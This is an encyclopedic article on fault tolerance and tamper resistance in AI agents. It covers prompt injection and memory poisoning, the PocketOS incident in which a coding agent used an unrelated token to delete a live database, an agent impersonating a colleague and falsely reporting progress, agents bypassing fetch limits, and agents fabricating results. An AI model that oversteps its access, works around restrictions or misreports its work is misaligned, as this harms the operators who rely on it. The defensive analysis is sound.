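# Fault Tolerance and Tamper Resistance in AI Agents

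## What can go wrong in an AI agent, and the classical ways to survive it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, calling software tools and reading the results, often over many steps and with little supervision. Fault tolerance is an agent's ability to keep doing its job, or to stop without causing harm, when one of its parts goes wrong. Tamper resistance is the same ability when someone deliberately interferes with the agent. Engineers developed the basic ideas for conventional computers long before language models existed. Many apply to agents, but several rely on assumptions that language models do not satisfy.

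### A short task, step by step

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its mailbox and bank account and asks it to pay the March invoice from a printing firm. The model can only read and write text. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, assembles the text the model reads, carries out the actions it requests and tracks the state of the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness.

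The orchestrator first gives the model the instruction, a list of tools and some notes from memory, including the printer's account number from an earlier payment. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request to search the mailbox. The orchestrator sends this to the mail service and adds the result to the model's text. The model finds the amount and writes another tool call, this time to transfer €480 through the bank. When the bank confirms the transfer, the model reports that the invoice is paid, and the orchestrator saves a note of the payment for next time.

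Each part of this small system can go wrong by accident, and each offers an attacker a way in:

| Part | Accident | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It reads €480 as €4,800 | Hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model |
| Orchestrator | A bug cuts off the end of a long email | Altered code or settings |
| Tools | The mail search returns last year's invoice | Hidden instructions in a tool's description |
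| Memory | The stored account number is out of date | A false account number, planted weeks earlier |
| Outside services | The bank's confirmation never arrives | An invoice with text telling the agent to pay someone else |
| Other agents | A garbled handover of the task | False reports from an agent under an attacker's control |

The doctored invoice is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides attackers' entry points into seven layers: the model, its reasoning, memory, tools, other agents, the wider ecosystem of software suppliers, and governance. It also sorts attacks by timing, from those that take effect within a single call to the model to those that stay in memory for weeks and act in an unrelated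 session.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state in the system, and a failure occurs when the system stops delivering what it should. A wrong digit in the supplier's stored account number is a fault, which stays dormant until someone pays that supplier. Once the agent copies the number into a payment, the task contains an error. If the bank transfers the money, the system has failed, but if the bank notices that the name and number do not match and refuses the payment, the error does not become a failure. Fault tolerance works by finding errors before they turn into failures. The same chain repeats at every level of a system, so a failure of the mail service is a fault for the agent that depends on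 it.

Failures differ in how visible they are. In a crash, a component stops or returns an error message, so the orchestrator can detect that something is wrong. In a silent failure, a component returns a wrong result that looks right. (Older texts may use the term differently. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.) A related problem, gray failure, is a lasting drop in the quality of a component that still responds normally.

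Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much a failure's visibility affects whether agents detect it. When a tool returned an explicit error, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates detection, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly. The rate for plausible wrong values is only 32 points above that false-alarm rate.

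Tampering is the deliberate, unauthorized alteration of an agent's inputs, memory, software, tools or messages. It can cause either a crash or a silent failure. An attacker who wants disruption may try to cause a crash, while one who wants money will usually prefer a silent failure.

### The classical responses

**Retry.** The simplest response to a failed request is to send it again, which works well when the cause was temporary. But after a timeout, the agent can't tell whether the action happened. If it was asking a bank to make a payment, the request may have been lost, the bank may have paid and its confirmation been lost, or the request may still be on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on six simulated services with faults of this kind. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because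 they checked the service's records before trying again. When the original request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because the check found nothing and the original then arrived after the retry. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of episodes.

More careful checking cannot fix the in-transit case, as Li proves by comparing two situations. In one, the request is lost and the agent must resend it to finish the task. In the other, the request will arrive late. The agent cannot tell these apart until the late request arrives, so an agent that always finishes the task in the first situation will sometimes act twice in the second. Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of episodes. Idempotency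 keys, unique labels on requests that let the service detect and ignore repeats, work better. Offering them on every action cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

**Redundancy.** A system can do the same work several times and compare the answers, or keep a spare ready to take over. This helps only as far as the copies make different mistakes. Identical computers protect well against hardware faults, which tend to strike one machine at a time, but a design mistake sits in every copy. Language models have the same weakness: as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out, replicas of one model tend to share errors, so a vote can bring agreement without correctness. The same holds for verifiers, components that check results separately from whatever produced them. Two verifiers both miss a mistake with probability

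Pr(first misses) × Pr(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two verifiers each miss one mistake in ten and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. But if the second overlooks eight in ten of the mistakes that got past the first, together they miss eight in a hundred, so the second adds very little. Groups whose members may lie are also limited in how many liars they can outvote.

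**Checkpoint and rollback.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state, and rollback means restoring it and continuing from there. This suits faults caused by rare coincidences, which probably will not recur. It does not help when the saved state already contains the fault, or when the agent follows the same bad plan again. In a study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35.

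**Compensation** is a new action that offsets one that can't be undone, such as a correction to a sent email or a refund of a completed transfer. It can also fail, and it rarely restores the original situation exactly. Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer had paid twice until the refund arrived. Compensation is another term with a different meaning in the older literature, where Avižienis and colleagues use it for hiding errors with spare copies.

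**Degraded service.** A system that cannot do everything may still do something useful. If the bank connection becomes unreliable, the invoice agent could keep preparing payments and leave a person to send them. The system has to tell its users about the change, or they will mistake partial work for complete work. A system with spares also has to report each failure that a spare covers, or the spares can fail one after another without anyone noticing until none is left.

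**Safe stop.** Sometimes the best option is to halt and hand the problem to a person. Engineers call a system fail-stop if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting, and fail-safe if all its failures are minor. Stopping leaves the invoice unpaid, but agents that stop can do better than agents that press on. In Li's tests, when a service offered no way to check whether an action had happened, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, and they duplicated 13% of actions. They duplicated about 30% when they could check for themselves and trusted what they found. The simulated operator always knew the truth, which real operators do not, so the advantage is probably smaller in practice. Designers can set a recovery budget, a fixed limit on the attempts, time or cost of repair, after which the system stops or asks for help.

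### The autonomic loop

Something still has to choose among these responses. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003), both at IBM, proposed that computers should make this choice themselves. IBM had warned in 2001 that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. In their design, an "autonomic manager" looks after another component, such as a disk, a database or a whole business application. The manager monitors the component, analyses what it observes, plans a change and executes it, then returns to monitoring. All four stages draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system.

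Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs five new modules. Minutes later, tests find wrong output in three of them, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of module dependencies to identify the faulty module, and sends a report to a programmer. Self-healing, in this tradition, means detecting a deviation, choosing a repair, applying it and checking the result without waiting for a person. Kephart and Chess still wanted the system to alert a programmer when no known repair fitted the diagnosis.

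Many self-healing designs for agents descend from this loop and, like it, depend on their monitoring and shared knowledge. If the monitoring stage receives only error messages, a failure that produces none never triggers a repair. Anyone who can alter the shared knowledge can make the manager carry out the wrong plan. Kephart and Chess listed defence against attack separately from self-healing, under "self-protection", though they expected the distinction to blur over time.

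### Three assumptions that agents break

Classical recovery usually relies on a repeated request being identical to the original. A conventional program stores the request and resends it unchanged. A language model writes it again, and Wang and colleagues observe that the new version may differ in content or form, so that a key made for the original no longer matches. How often this happens seems to depend on what remains in the model's context. Li found that, within a single run, agents facing a delayed request reused the original key in 432 of 490 retries, and none of those 432 produced a duplicate. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead restored an agent to a checkpoint from before the action, and the action happened twice in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without a restore. The experiment was small and used one model, but the duplicates probably occurred because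 the restore removed the old request and its key from the model's context. Keeping the key in the orchestrator, where the model cannot lose or rewrite it, would avoid the problem.

Another assumption is that undamaged data are good data. A checksum can confirm that a stored note hasn't changed since it was saved, but not that the note was true. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified". Every later copy of that summary is intact, but any decision that relies on it is unsound. An agent's memory therefore has to record where each fact came from and when, which ordinary integrity checks do not do.

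The remaining assumption, that restoring the system undoes the damage, can fail because agents act on services that belong to other people and keep their own state. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back in the company's chat system.

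### Accidents and attackers

Engineers can plan for accidents by measuring how often they happen, then adding enough protection to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. For example, if each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then all N steps succeed with probability p^N. At 99% per step, a 69-step task has a slightly less than even chance of finishing without an error. The formula is crude, since agents can recover from mistakes and one mistake often leads to another.

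An attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them at random from that distribution. If a filter stops 99% of hostile messages, someone sending them at random would, by the same arithmetic, have an even chance of getting one through after 69 attempts. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, may need far fewer. A real attacker also learns from each attempt and can reuse a successful message on every other agent with the same filter.

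In Li's results, one kind of timeout leads to duplicates only 0.5% of the time, and another does so more than half the time. An operator worried about accidents might be reassured if most timeouts are of the first kind. But an attacker who controls the service at the other end can decide when requests complete, and so can choose the second kind. The classical responses can even help the attacker. A retry offers another chance, and five copies of one model may all obey the same injected instruction.

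Protection against tampering therefore has three parts, each needing separate attention. Prevention limits what an attacker can do, for example by requiring approval before the agent pays a new account, regardless of what text the agent reads. Detection finds alterations. A digital signature can show that someone has changed a file, but it cannot expose a false statement that came in through a permitted channel. Chu adds that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another, so a filter on incoming email cannot show whether the agent's memory has been altered.

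Recovering from tampering takes more than recovering from a crash. The operator must have a clean copy that the attacker could not reach, cancel any passwords or permissions the attacker may have taken, and know when the tampering began. If someone planted the false account number a month ago, last week's checkpoint contains it too. Chu's survey, which covers research up to April 2026, found no benchmark that tests attacks that unfold over several sessions like this.

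## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for the company deleted its live database with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted it. Nobody had tampered with the agent or asked it to delete anything. Several protections existed, but some relied on the agent obeying written instructions and others applied to deletion methods it did not use.

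### The sequence of events

Most details of the incident come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of a system where developers test changes, when it found that a login credential did not match what a service expected. The agent chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.

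To delete the volume, the agent needed authorization from Railway. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that gives its holder certain rights, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the company instructions. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held PocketOS's production data, the live records its customers were using.

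Crane's post places the deletion on 24 April. The post is dated 25 April, as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) shows, and in it Crane wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon" and called 23 April the day before the incident. Some accounts date the deletion to 25 April, probably because they used the date of the post.

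Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data, and the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. That Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some of the newest customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment processor was still billing them.

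Railway eventually recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, announcing the recovery. TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour. That hour presumably started when the chief executive stepped in, since Crane had already waited more than a day.

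Railway gave its own account in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's account about the request, the token and the lack of any instruction to delete. The two accounts differ on whether Railway offered more limited tokens and on what happened to the backups. Neither writer was neutral, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's products for AI agents.

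### Why the protections failed

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor had added its own. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a request to a hosting company, although its purpose clearly did. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model wrote this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, afterwards in answer to a question, so it may not describe what actually led to the deletion. Better wording of the rules might have made the deletion less likely, but it could not have made it impossible, because the agent still held a token that Railway would accept.

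Cursor also advertised guardrails that can stop commands harmful to production systems. Crane does not explain why they failed to stop this one, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

Crane's token covered the whole account, which gave the agent far more power than managing web domains required. Crane argues that every Railway token had unlimited rights and that the company gave no warning of this. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

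Both descriptions may be partly right, because a token can be limited in which systems it can reach and in which actions it permits. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict the systems a token can reach. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database. But if Crane needed to manage domains for the live site, even a token limited to that site might have allowed its holder to delete the database. Crane wanted a token that could only change domains.

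Staging and production were separate environments, and Railway designed environments so that an action in one would not affect another. But an account-wide token works in all of them, so the separation depended on the agent choosing the right volume.

When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their systems, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, and the customer could cancel in the meantime. The agent used an older part of Railway's API, which deleted volumes immediately, without asking for confirmation. Railway had built that interface for automated scripts, whose authors expect a valid request to run at once, and had put the delay in the dashboard, where it expected people to make mistakes.

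The deletion also affected the volume's ordinary backups, and PocketOS could not restore them itself. Crane found a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and argues that a copy stored alongside the original is not a real backup. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which leaves open whether their data still existed.

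Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery, but it probably came from these backups. The agent could not access them, which is probably why they survived. Because PocketOS could not access them either, it had to wait for Railway to act.

### What Railway changed

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and began delaying the deletion of backups. With both changes in place, the agent could still have found the token and deleted the volume, and PocketOS would probably still have gone offline for a while, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong. But Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, and the changes would have let him reverse it without waiting for Railway.

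| Measure | Status after the incident | Effect it would have had on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay for deletions through the API | In place | Reversible, but not prevented |
| Delayed deletion of backups | In place | Reversible, but not prevented |
| Clearer choice between types of token | Under review | Prevented, if Crane had chosen a token that could not reach the live volume |
| Browser login with short-lived tokens for AI tools | Already available | Prevented, if no long-lived token had remained on the computer |
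| Confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself | Crane's demand; not among the changes Railway announced | Prevented, if the person asked had refused |

Unlike confirmation, delayed deletion lets existing scripts keep working, because Railway still accepts their requests. But it helps only if someone notices the loss within 48 hours. PocketOS's customers noticed at once, but a company might take longer to miss an archive it opens once a year. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect against an agent that logs in to a database and deletes its data.

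Undoing the deletion would also still have required a person. Researchers have built agent systems that try to undo actions automatically, but these systems have limits too.

### A similar loss at DataTalks.Club

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev published under the name alexeyondata, gives a timeline. On 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud systems and records everything it manages in a state file. The agent had advised keeping a new website separate from the existing course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

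Grigorev had recently changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, so Terraform was now using the old state file, which listed the live platform. When the agent proposed using Terraform to delete everything listed in that file, Grigorev let it go ahead.

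The command deleted two and a half years of coursework and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, still had a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored it about 24 hours later. To get a quick response, Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to the bill.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but the mistake alone would not have destroyed the database. Grigorev explained in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had also turned off the agent's requests for permission. He saw and accepted the final command without knowing which systems it would delete. This is a weakness in Crane's demand for confirmation, because a person's approval is a useful check only if they can see exactly what the action will affect. Requiring the user to type the volume's name, as Crane suggests, would help, provided the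 name makes clear that the data are live.

Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and turned on deletion protection. He also began storing backups separately from the database and set up a nightly job that restores a backup and runs a simple query on it. The job tests whether recovery works, since a backup file can exist and still fail to restore. He kept development and production in one Amazon account because running two seemed too much work for one person, though he thought a larger team should separate them.

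### Why an emergency stop would have been too late

An operator might hope to halt an agent once it starts doing something dangerous. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system that does this covers the company's research work and also stops model output if the system itself breaks down.

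The two times describe different systems, because PocketOS was using a commercial coding tool outside OpenAI's research infrastructure. Still, if someone had ordered a halt when the agent sent its request, the deletion could have finished 26 seconds before the 35-second limit. Even a faster stop might not have helped, because stopping the model would not have cancelled the request once Railway had accepted it.

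The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In August 2026, OpenAI's rule was to halt a flagged process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. This rule is reasonable for an agent that misbehaves over hours, because a halt limits further damage, but it offers little protection against a single irreversible request.

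A check that runs before the action avoids the timing problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model trained to detect particular behaviour, that blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it to catch attempts to escape from test environments, so it might not have flagged an ordinary request to delete a volume. A suitable check for PocketOS would have had to detect that the request was destructive and that the volume was live.

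Checks of this kind also have to cope with agents that try to get around obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

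The agent at PocketOS behaved similarly when it ran into a credential problem and went looking for a token. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev concludes from such behaviour that operators should make sure an agent working on a test system has no access to the live one. They should not rely on blocking particular commands, because a capable agent can often find another command with the same effect.

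### How often this happens

The PocketOS case shows that such a deletion can happen with widely used commercial tools, but not how often. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many times agents with similar access did comparable tasks without causing harm. Crane lists several earlier complaints about Cursor, but these only add to the count of failures.

Collections of incidents have the same gap. The AI Incident Database (2026) includes the PocketOS deletion because people reported it, and they are more likely to report a dramatic loss than one a company quietly reversed. Its entry reproduces a news article written before the data was recovered. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" without mentioning that Railway later restored the data. Estimates of the average damage from such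 incidents could be too high if they relied on these entries.

Controlled tests do have a known number of trials, but their results depend on their setup. According to hugobowne's notes on an Anthropic safety document, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using, behaved destructively in 40–48% of trials in one set of coding tests where the evaluators supplied the beginning of the model's output. The figure is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it does not measure how often the model behaves destructively in ordinary coding tasks.

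## A self-healing orchestrator for failed tool calls

The agent at PocketOS ran into a credential problem and improvised a repair. A self-healing orchestrator leaves less of that choice to the model. It infers what kind of failure occurred and applies a repair its designers chose in advance. Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested such a design in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*. Their design adapts Kephart and Chess's autonomic loop to language models. In simulation, it did better than plain retrying, especially when each method had only one recovery attempt. Recovery is harder in real services because their failures are less predictable and often harder to classify.

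### One failed call, from detection to repair

Suppose an online shop's agent has to tell a customer when a spare part will arrive. It needs three tool calls, to find the order, check the stock and estimate the delivery time. The stock service does not reply.

The orchestrator records the arguments, result and duration of every call. It detects a failure by comparing this record with what a working call should produce. Here the signal is a timeout. Other signals include a missing field, two conflicting documents, and an action the agent keeps repeating without progress.

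The orchestrator then diagnoses the failure. This step is separate from detection because one signal can have several causes. An empty reply from the stock service could mean the service is broken or that the agent asked about a part number that does not exist. The orchestrator infers the likely class of failure from the signal and the history of the run, but this inference can be wrong.

It then chooses a repair according to a policy:

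R = π(S, x, C, B)

R is the repair and π is the rule for choosing it. S is the state of the run, including the task, the plan, the results so far and any earlier repairs. The signal is x, the inferred failure class is C, and the remaining recovery budget is B. In the example, x is the timeout, C is "tool timeout or unavailable tool", and R is to wait briefly and retry. If the service times out again, S and B have changed, so the same rule may choose a different repair, such as querying another stock system.

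Finally, a verifier checks the repaired result, for example whether it is complete and supported by the evidence. If the verifier rejects the result, the rejection becomes a new signal and the loop starts again. The verifier also checks the final answer when nothing seems to have gone wrong, which makes it the loop's main protection against silent failures. The orchestrator logs each signal, diagnosis, repair and verdict so engineers can reconstruct what happened.

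### Matching the repair to the failure

The core of the design is a table that links each class of failure to suitable repairs:

| Failure class | Typical signals | Repairs | Give up when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout or unavailable tool | No reply, rate limit | Wait and retry; use an equivalent tool; plan around it | Timeouts continue or no substitute exists |
| Invalid arguments | Missing field, wrong data type | Correct or rewrite the call | The tool keeps rejecting it |
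| Malformed or incomplete output | Empty or unreadable reply | Request corrected output; use another tool | The output is still invalid |
| Wrong tool | Irrelevant result | Replan the step with a different tool | The agent keeps choosing badly |
| Stale or missing context | Outdated document, weak evidence | Refresh the data; query another source | The evidence is still inadequate |
| Contradictory evidence | Two sources disagree | Consult an independent source; ask the user | The budget runs out first |
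| Failed verification | Unsupported claim | Find evidence and rewrite the answer from it | The answer still fails |
| Loop | Repeated actions, no progress | Break the loop; replan from a checkpoint; ask for help | The budget runs out |

The choice of repair matters because faults in individual calls can affect most tasks. Suppose each of the agent's three calls independently has a 0.3 chance of a fault. The chance that all three avoid one is 0.7³, or 34.3%, so 65.7% of tasks meet at least one fault.

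If every fault is a passing timeout, one retry per call cuts the chance that a call fails from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. All three calls then succeed in 0.91³, or about 75%, of tasks, up from 34.3%. But if the fault is that the stock service is reading yesterday's list, a retry returns the same list, so the success rate stays at 34.3% however often the agent repeats the call. The orchestrator has to refresh the list or query another source.

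The table has no row for a rejected credential, the problem that started the PocketOS incident. Babu and Agrawal mention that such errors may require new authorization and that some deployments should restrict the available repairs. A cautious designer would add a row whose only repair is to ask a person.

### Budgets and stopping

To enforce the recovery budget, the orchestrator keeps counters for retries, new plans, tool substitutions and switches to a stronger model, along with limits on time and cost. After each repair it subtracts what the repair used:

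B(next) = B − ΔB(R)

Failed repairs count too, since they have already taken time and money. The policy prioritizes cheap, local repairs, such as correcting one argument, over replanning, which may discard useful work.

The loop ends when the budget runs out or no permitted repair remains. If a partial result is safe to return, the orchestrator returns it with a note about what is missing. For example, the shop's agent could confirm the order and say that it cannot currently give a delivery date. If no partial result is safe to return, the orchestrator escalates to a person or stops. The algorithm does not specify how to judge whether a partial result is safe, which for some tasks is the hardest decision in the loop.

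Whether a model stops retrying also depends on how the orchestrator reports the failure to the model. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave models errors that no retry could fix, such as a refusal of access. Without intervention, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases. When the software replaced the failed call in the conversation with a note, the model stopped in only 2%, even though the note said that retrying would not help. When the software kept the failed call and added the same note after it, the model stopped in 100%. Most other models showed little difference between the two versions, but the Llama result shows that deleting failed calls from the conversation can do harm.

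In the same study, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the failed call kept and the note added, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the note, it reported the problem in seven runs, and in five it wrote a results file with data it could not have obtained.

An agent can also stop too early. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents handed a temporary failure to a person in ten of 816 runs, although they could still have repaired it themselves. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) found a more serious version in tests on a working installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Some agents received recovery advice, and others received a neutral reminder to take one more turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.33 percentage points. In all 20 cases where only the reminder led to success, the test software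 had injected a rate-limit error lasting one or five seconds, and the advised agent gave up. This may be because the advice ended by telling agents to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked.

For two other models, the advice made differences of 0.00 and +1.06 points, too little to show an effect in either direction. By contrast, a single automatic retry raised GPT-4o mini's complete successes under rate limits from 21 to 46 out of 48. So for simple temporary faults, it seems better to build the repair into the orchestrator than to explain it to the model. The benefit may shrink as models improve. In later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable task with the automatic recovery alone.

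### Results in simulation

Babu and Agrawal wrote 100 synthetic tasks, such as looking up a policy, calculating a cost or resolving a contradiction between documents. They injected seven types of fault into simulated tools, with a probability between 0 and 0.5 at each eligible tool call. They tested five methods on every task at six fault levels with three random seeds, for a total of 9,000 runs. In these runs they used a deterministic program instead of a language model, so that the results would depend only on the orchestration.

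The self-healing orchestrator completed 98.8% of tasks. The completion rate was 94.5% with retrying alone, 94.1% with a loop that alternates between reasoning and acting, and 93.8% with replanning from the beginning. A fixed workflow with no recovery completed 70.1%.

These totals understate the difference between the methods because about 70% of runs had no faults. Of the runs that did, self-healing completed about 96% and retrying about 81%. Self-healing made 45% more calls than retrying, counting tool, planner and verifier calls equally.

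Performance varied considerably between fault classes:

| Injected fault | Retry alone | Self-healing |
|---|---|---|
| Stale context | 73.1% | 100.0% |
| Contradictory evidence | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| Malformed output | 68.8% | 98.2% |
| Partial response | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Changed data format | 62.7% | 89.6% |
| Timeout | 62.9% | 79.3% |
| Unavailable tool | 64.4% | 75.3% |

Most of these rates are below the averages for runs with faults, probably because a run that hit several faults before its budget ran out counts under each of them. Self-healing did worst on timeouts and unavailable tools. Unless an equivalent tool exists, the table of repairs lists little besides retrying for these faults, so diagnosing them correctly helps less.

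Retrying succeeded in 73.1% of runs with stale context, more often than with timeouts, even though a retry should not fix stale data. This is likely because the simulation draws a new random fault for every recovery attempt, so a retry can make stale data fresh. The test therefore probably overstates how well retrying works on faults that persist in reality. It is also weak evidence about long outages, since a simulated tool that was unavailable may be working on the next attempt.

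With one recovery attempt, self-healing completed 94.0% of tasks, replanning 88.2% and retrying 85.3%. With five attempts, they completed 100.0%, 99.3% and 99.2%. Retrying with two attempts (93.8%) did about as well as self-healing with one. Diagnosing the fault is therefore most useful when each attempt uses a lot of resources or time is short. If attempts use few resources and faults pass quickly, a simple retry is nearly as good.

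Babu and Agrawal also removed parts of the system one at a time, using only runs with a nonzero fault probability. The complete system succeeded in 99.3% of these runs. Removing the classifier lowered this to 95.7%, and so did removing the targeted repairs, as one would expect, since each is useless without the other. Removing the logs or the verifier did not change the success rate. The verifier added one call to each run but didn't help here, because all these faults produced a visible signal.

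Repairing one type of fault better does not always lead to more completed tasks. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), which also uses simulated faults, repair-based methods recovered from about half of timeouts, but their overall success rate was no higher than that of a simpler method that made fewer calls. The repair-based methods also broke more of the benchmark's rules when a tool's data format changed.

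### Checking for plausible wrong answers

In a separate test of silent failures, Babu and Agrawal replaced some correct tool results with wrong but plausible ones that produced no error. The self-healing system returned no wrong answers with the verifier, but without it returned wrong answers in 17.6% of runs, the worst result of any method. The other methods, none of which had a verifier, ranged from 13.2% to 15.5%. Their order probably means little, because none of them could detect the faults and each received its own random draw.

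The 0% figure needs even more caution. The verifier relied on the tasks' own success criteria, and the injected answers were wrong because they violated those criteria. The verifier therefore had something close to an answer key, whereas one for the shop's agent would not have the true delivery date to check against.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested verification under more realistic conditions. Four language models worked with real files and databases while the researchers injected faults. Of 2,100 runs with planned faults, 17.3% ended with the agent stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Incomplete data led to such answers most often, in 38.3% of the runs with that fault. In one example, the agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

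The first verifier used a language model to judge whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers (39 times) almost as often as wrong ones (46 times). The final version used ordinary code to check whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' results, and to recalculate totals where it could. A second language model checked for other problems, such as an answer to the wrong question. Together these checks reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%.

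They helped much less with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If half the rows are missing, the agent can still correctly sum the rows it received, so recalculating the sum does not reveal the problem. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because it activated only after an error and missing rows did not produce one.

A verifier can instead learn what normal results look like. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) extracts rules from fault-free runs, for example that a certain price is always positive or that one figure is always a fixed multiple of another. These rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and raised false alarms on 1.39% of sound results. Detection fell to 46% for fault types that were based on a published list of real incidents and lay outside the types of rule the system had learned.

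When a result broke a rule, the monitor attached a warning and a list of tools the agent could use instead. Completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, while removing the details of what was wrong made no detectable difference. Babu and Agrawal found that diagnosis matters, but their software chose the repair itself and needed a diagnosis to do so. Panthi and Abdelfattah left the choice to the model, which mainly needed the list of options.

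### How far the simulation carries over

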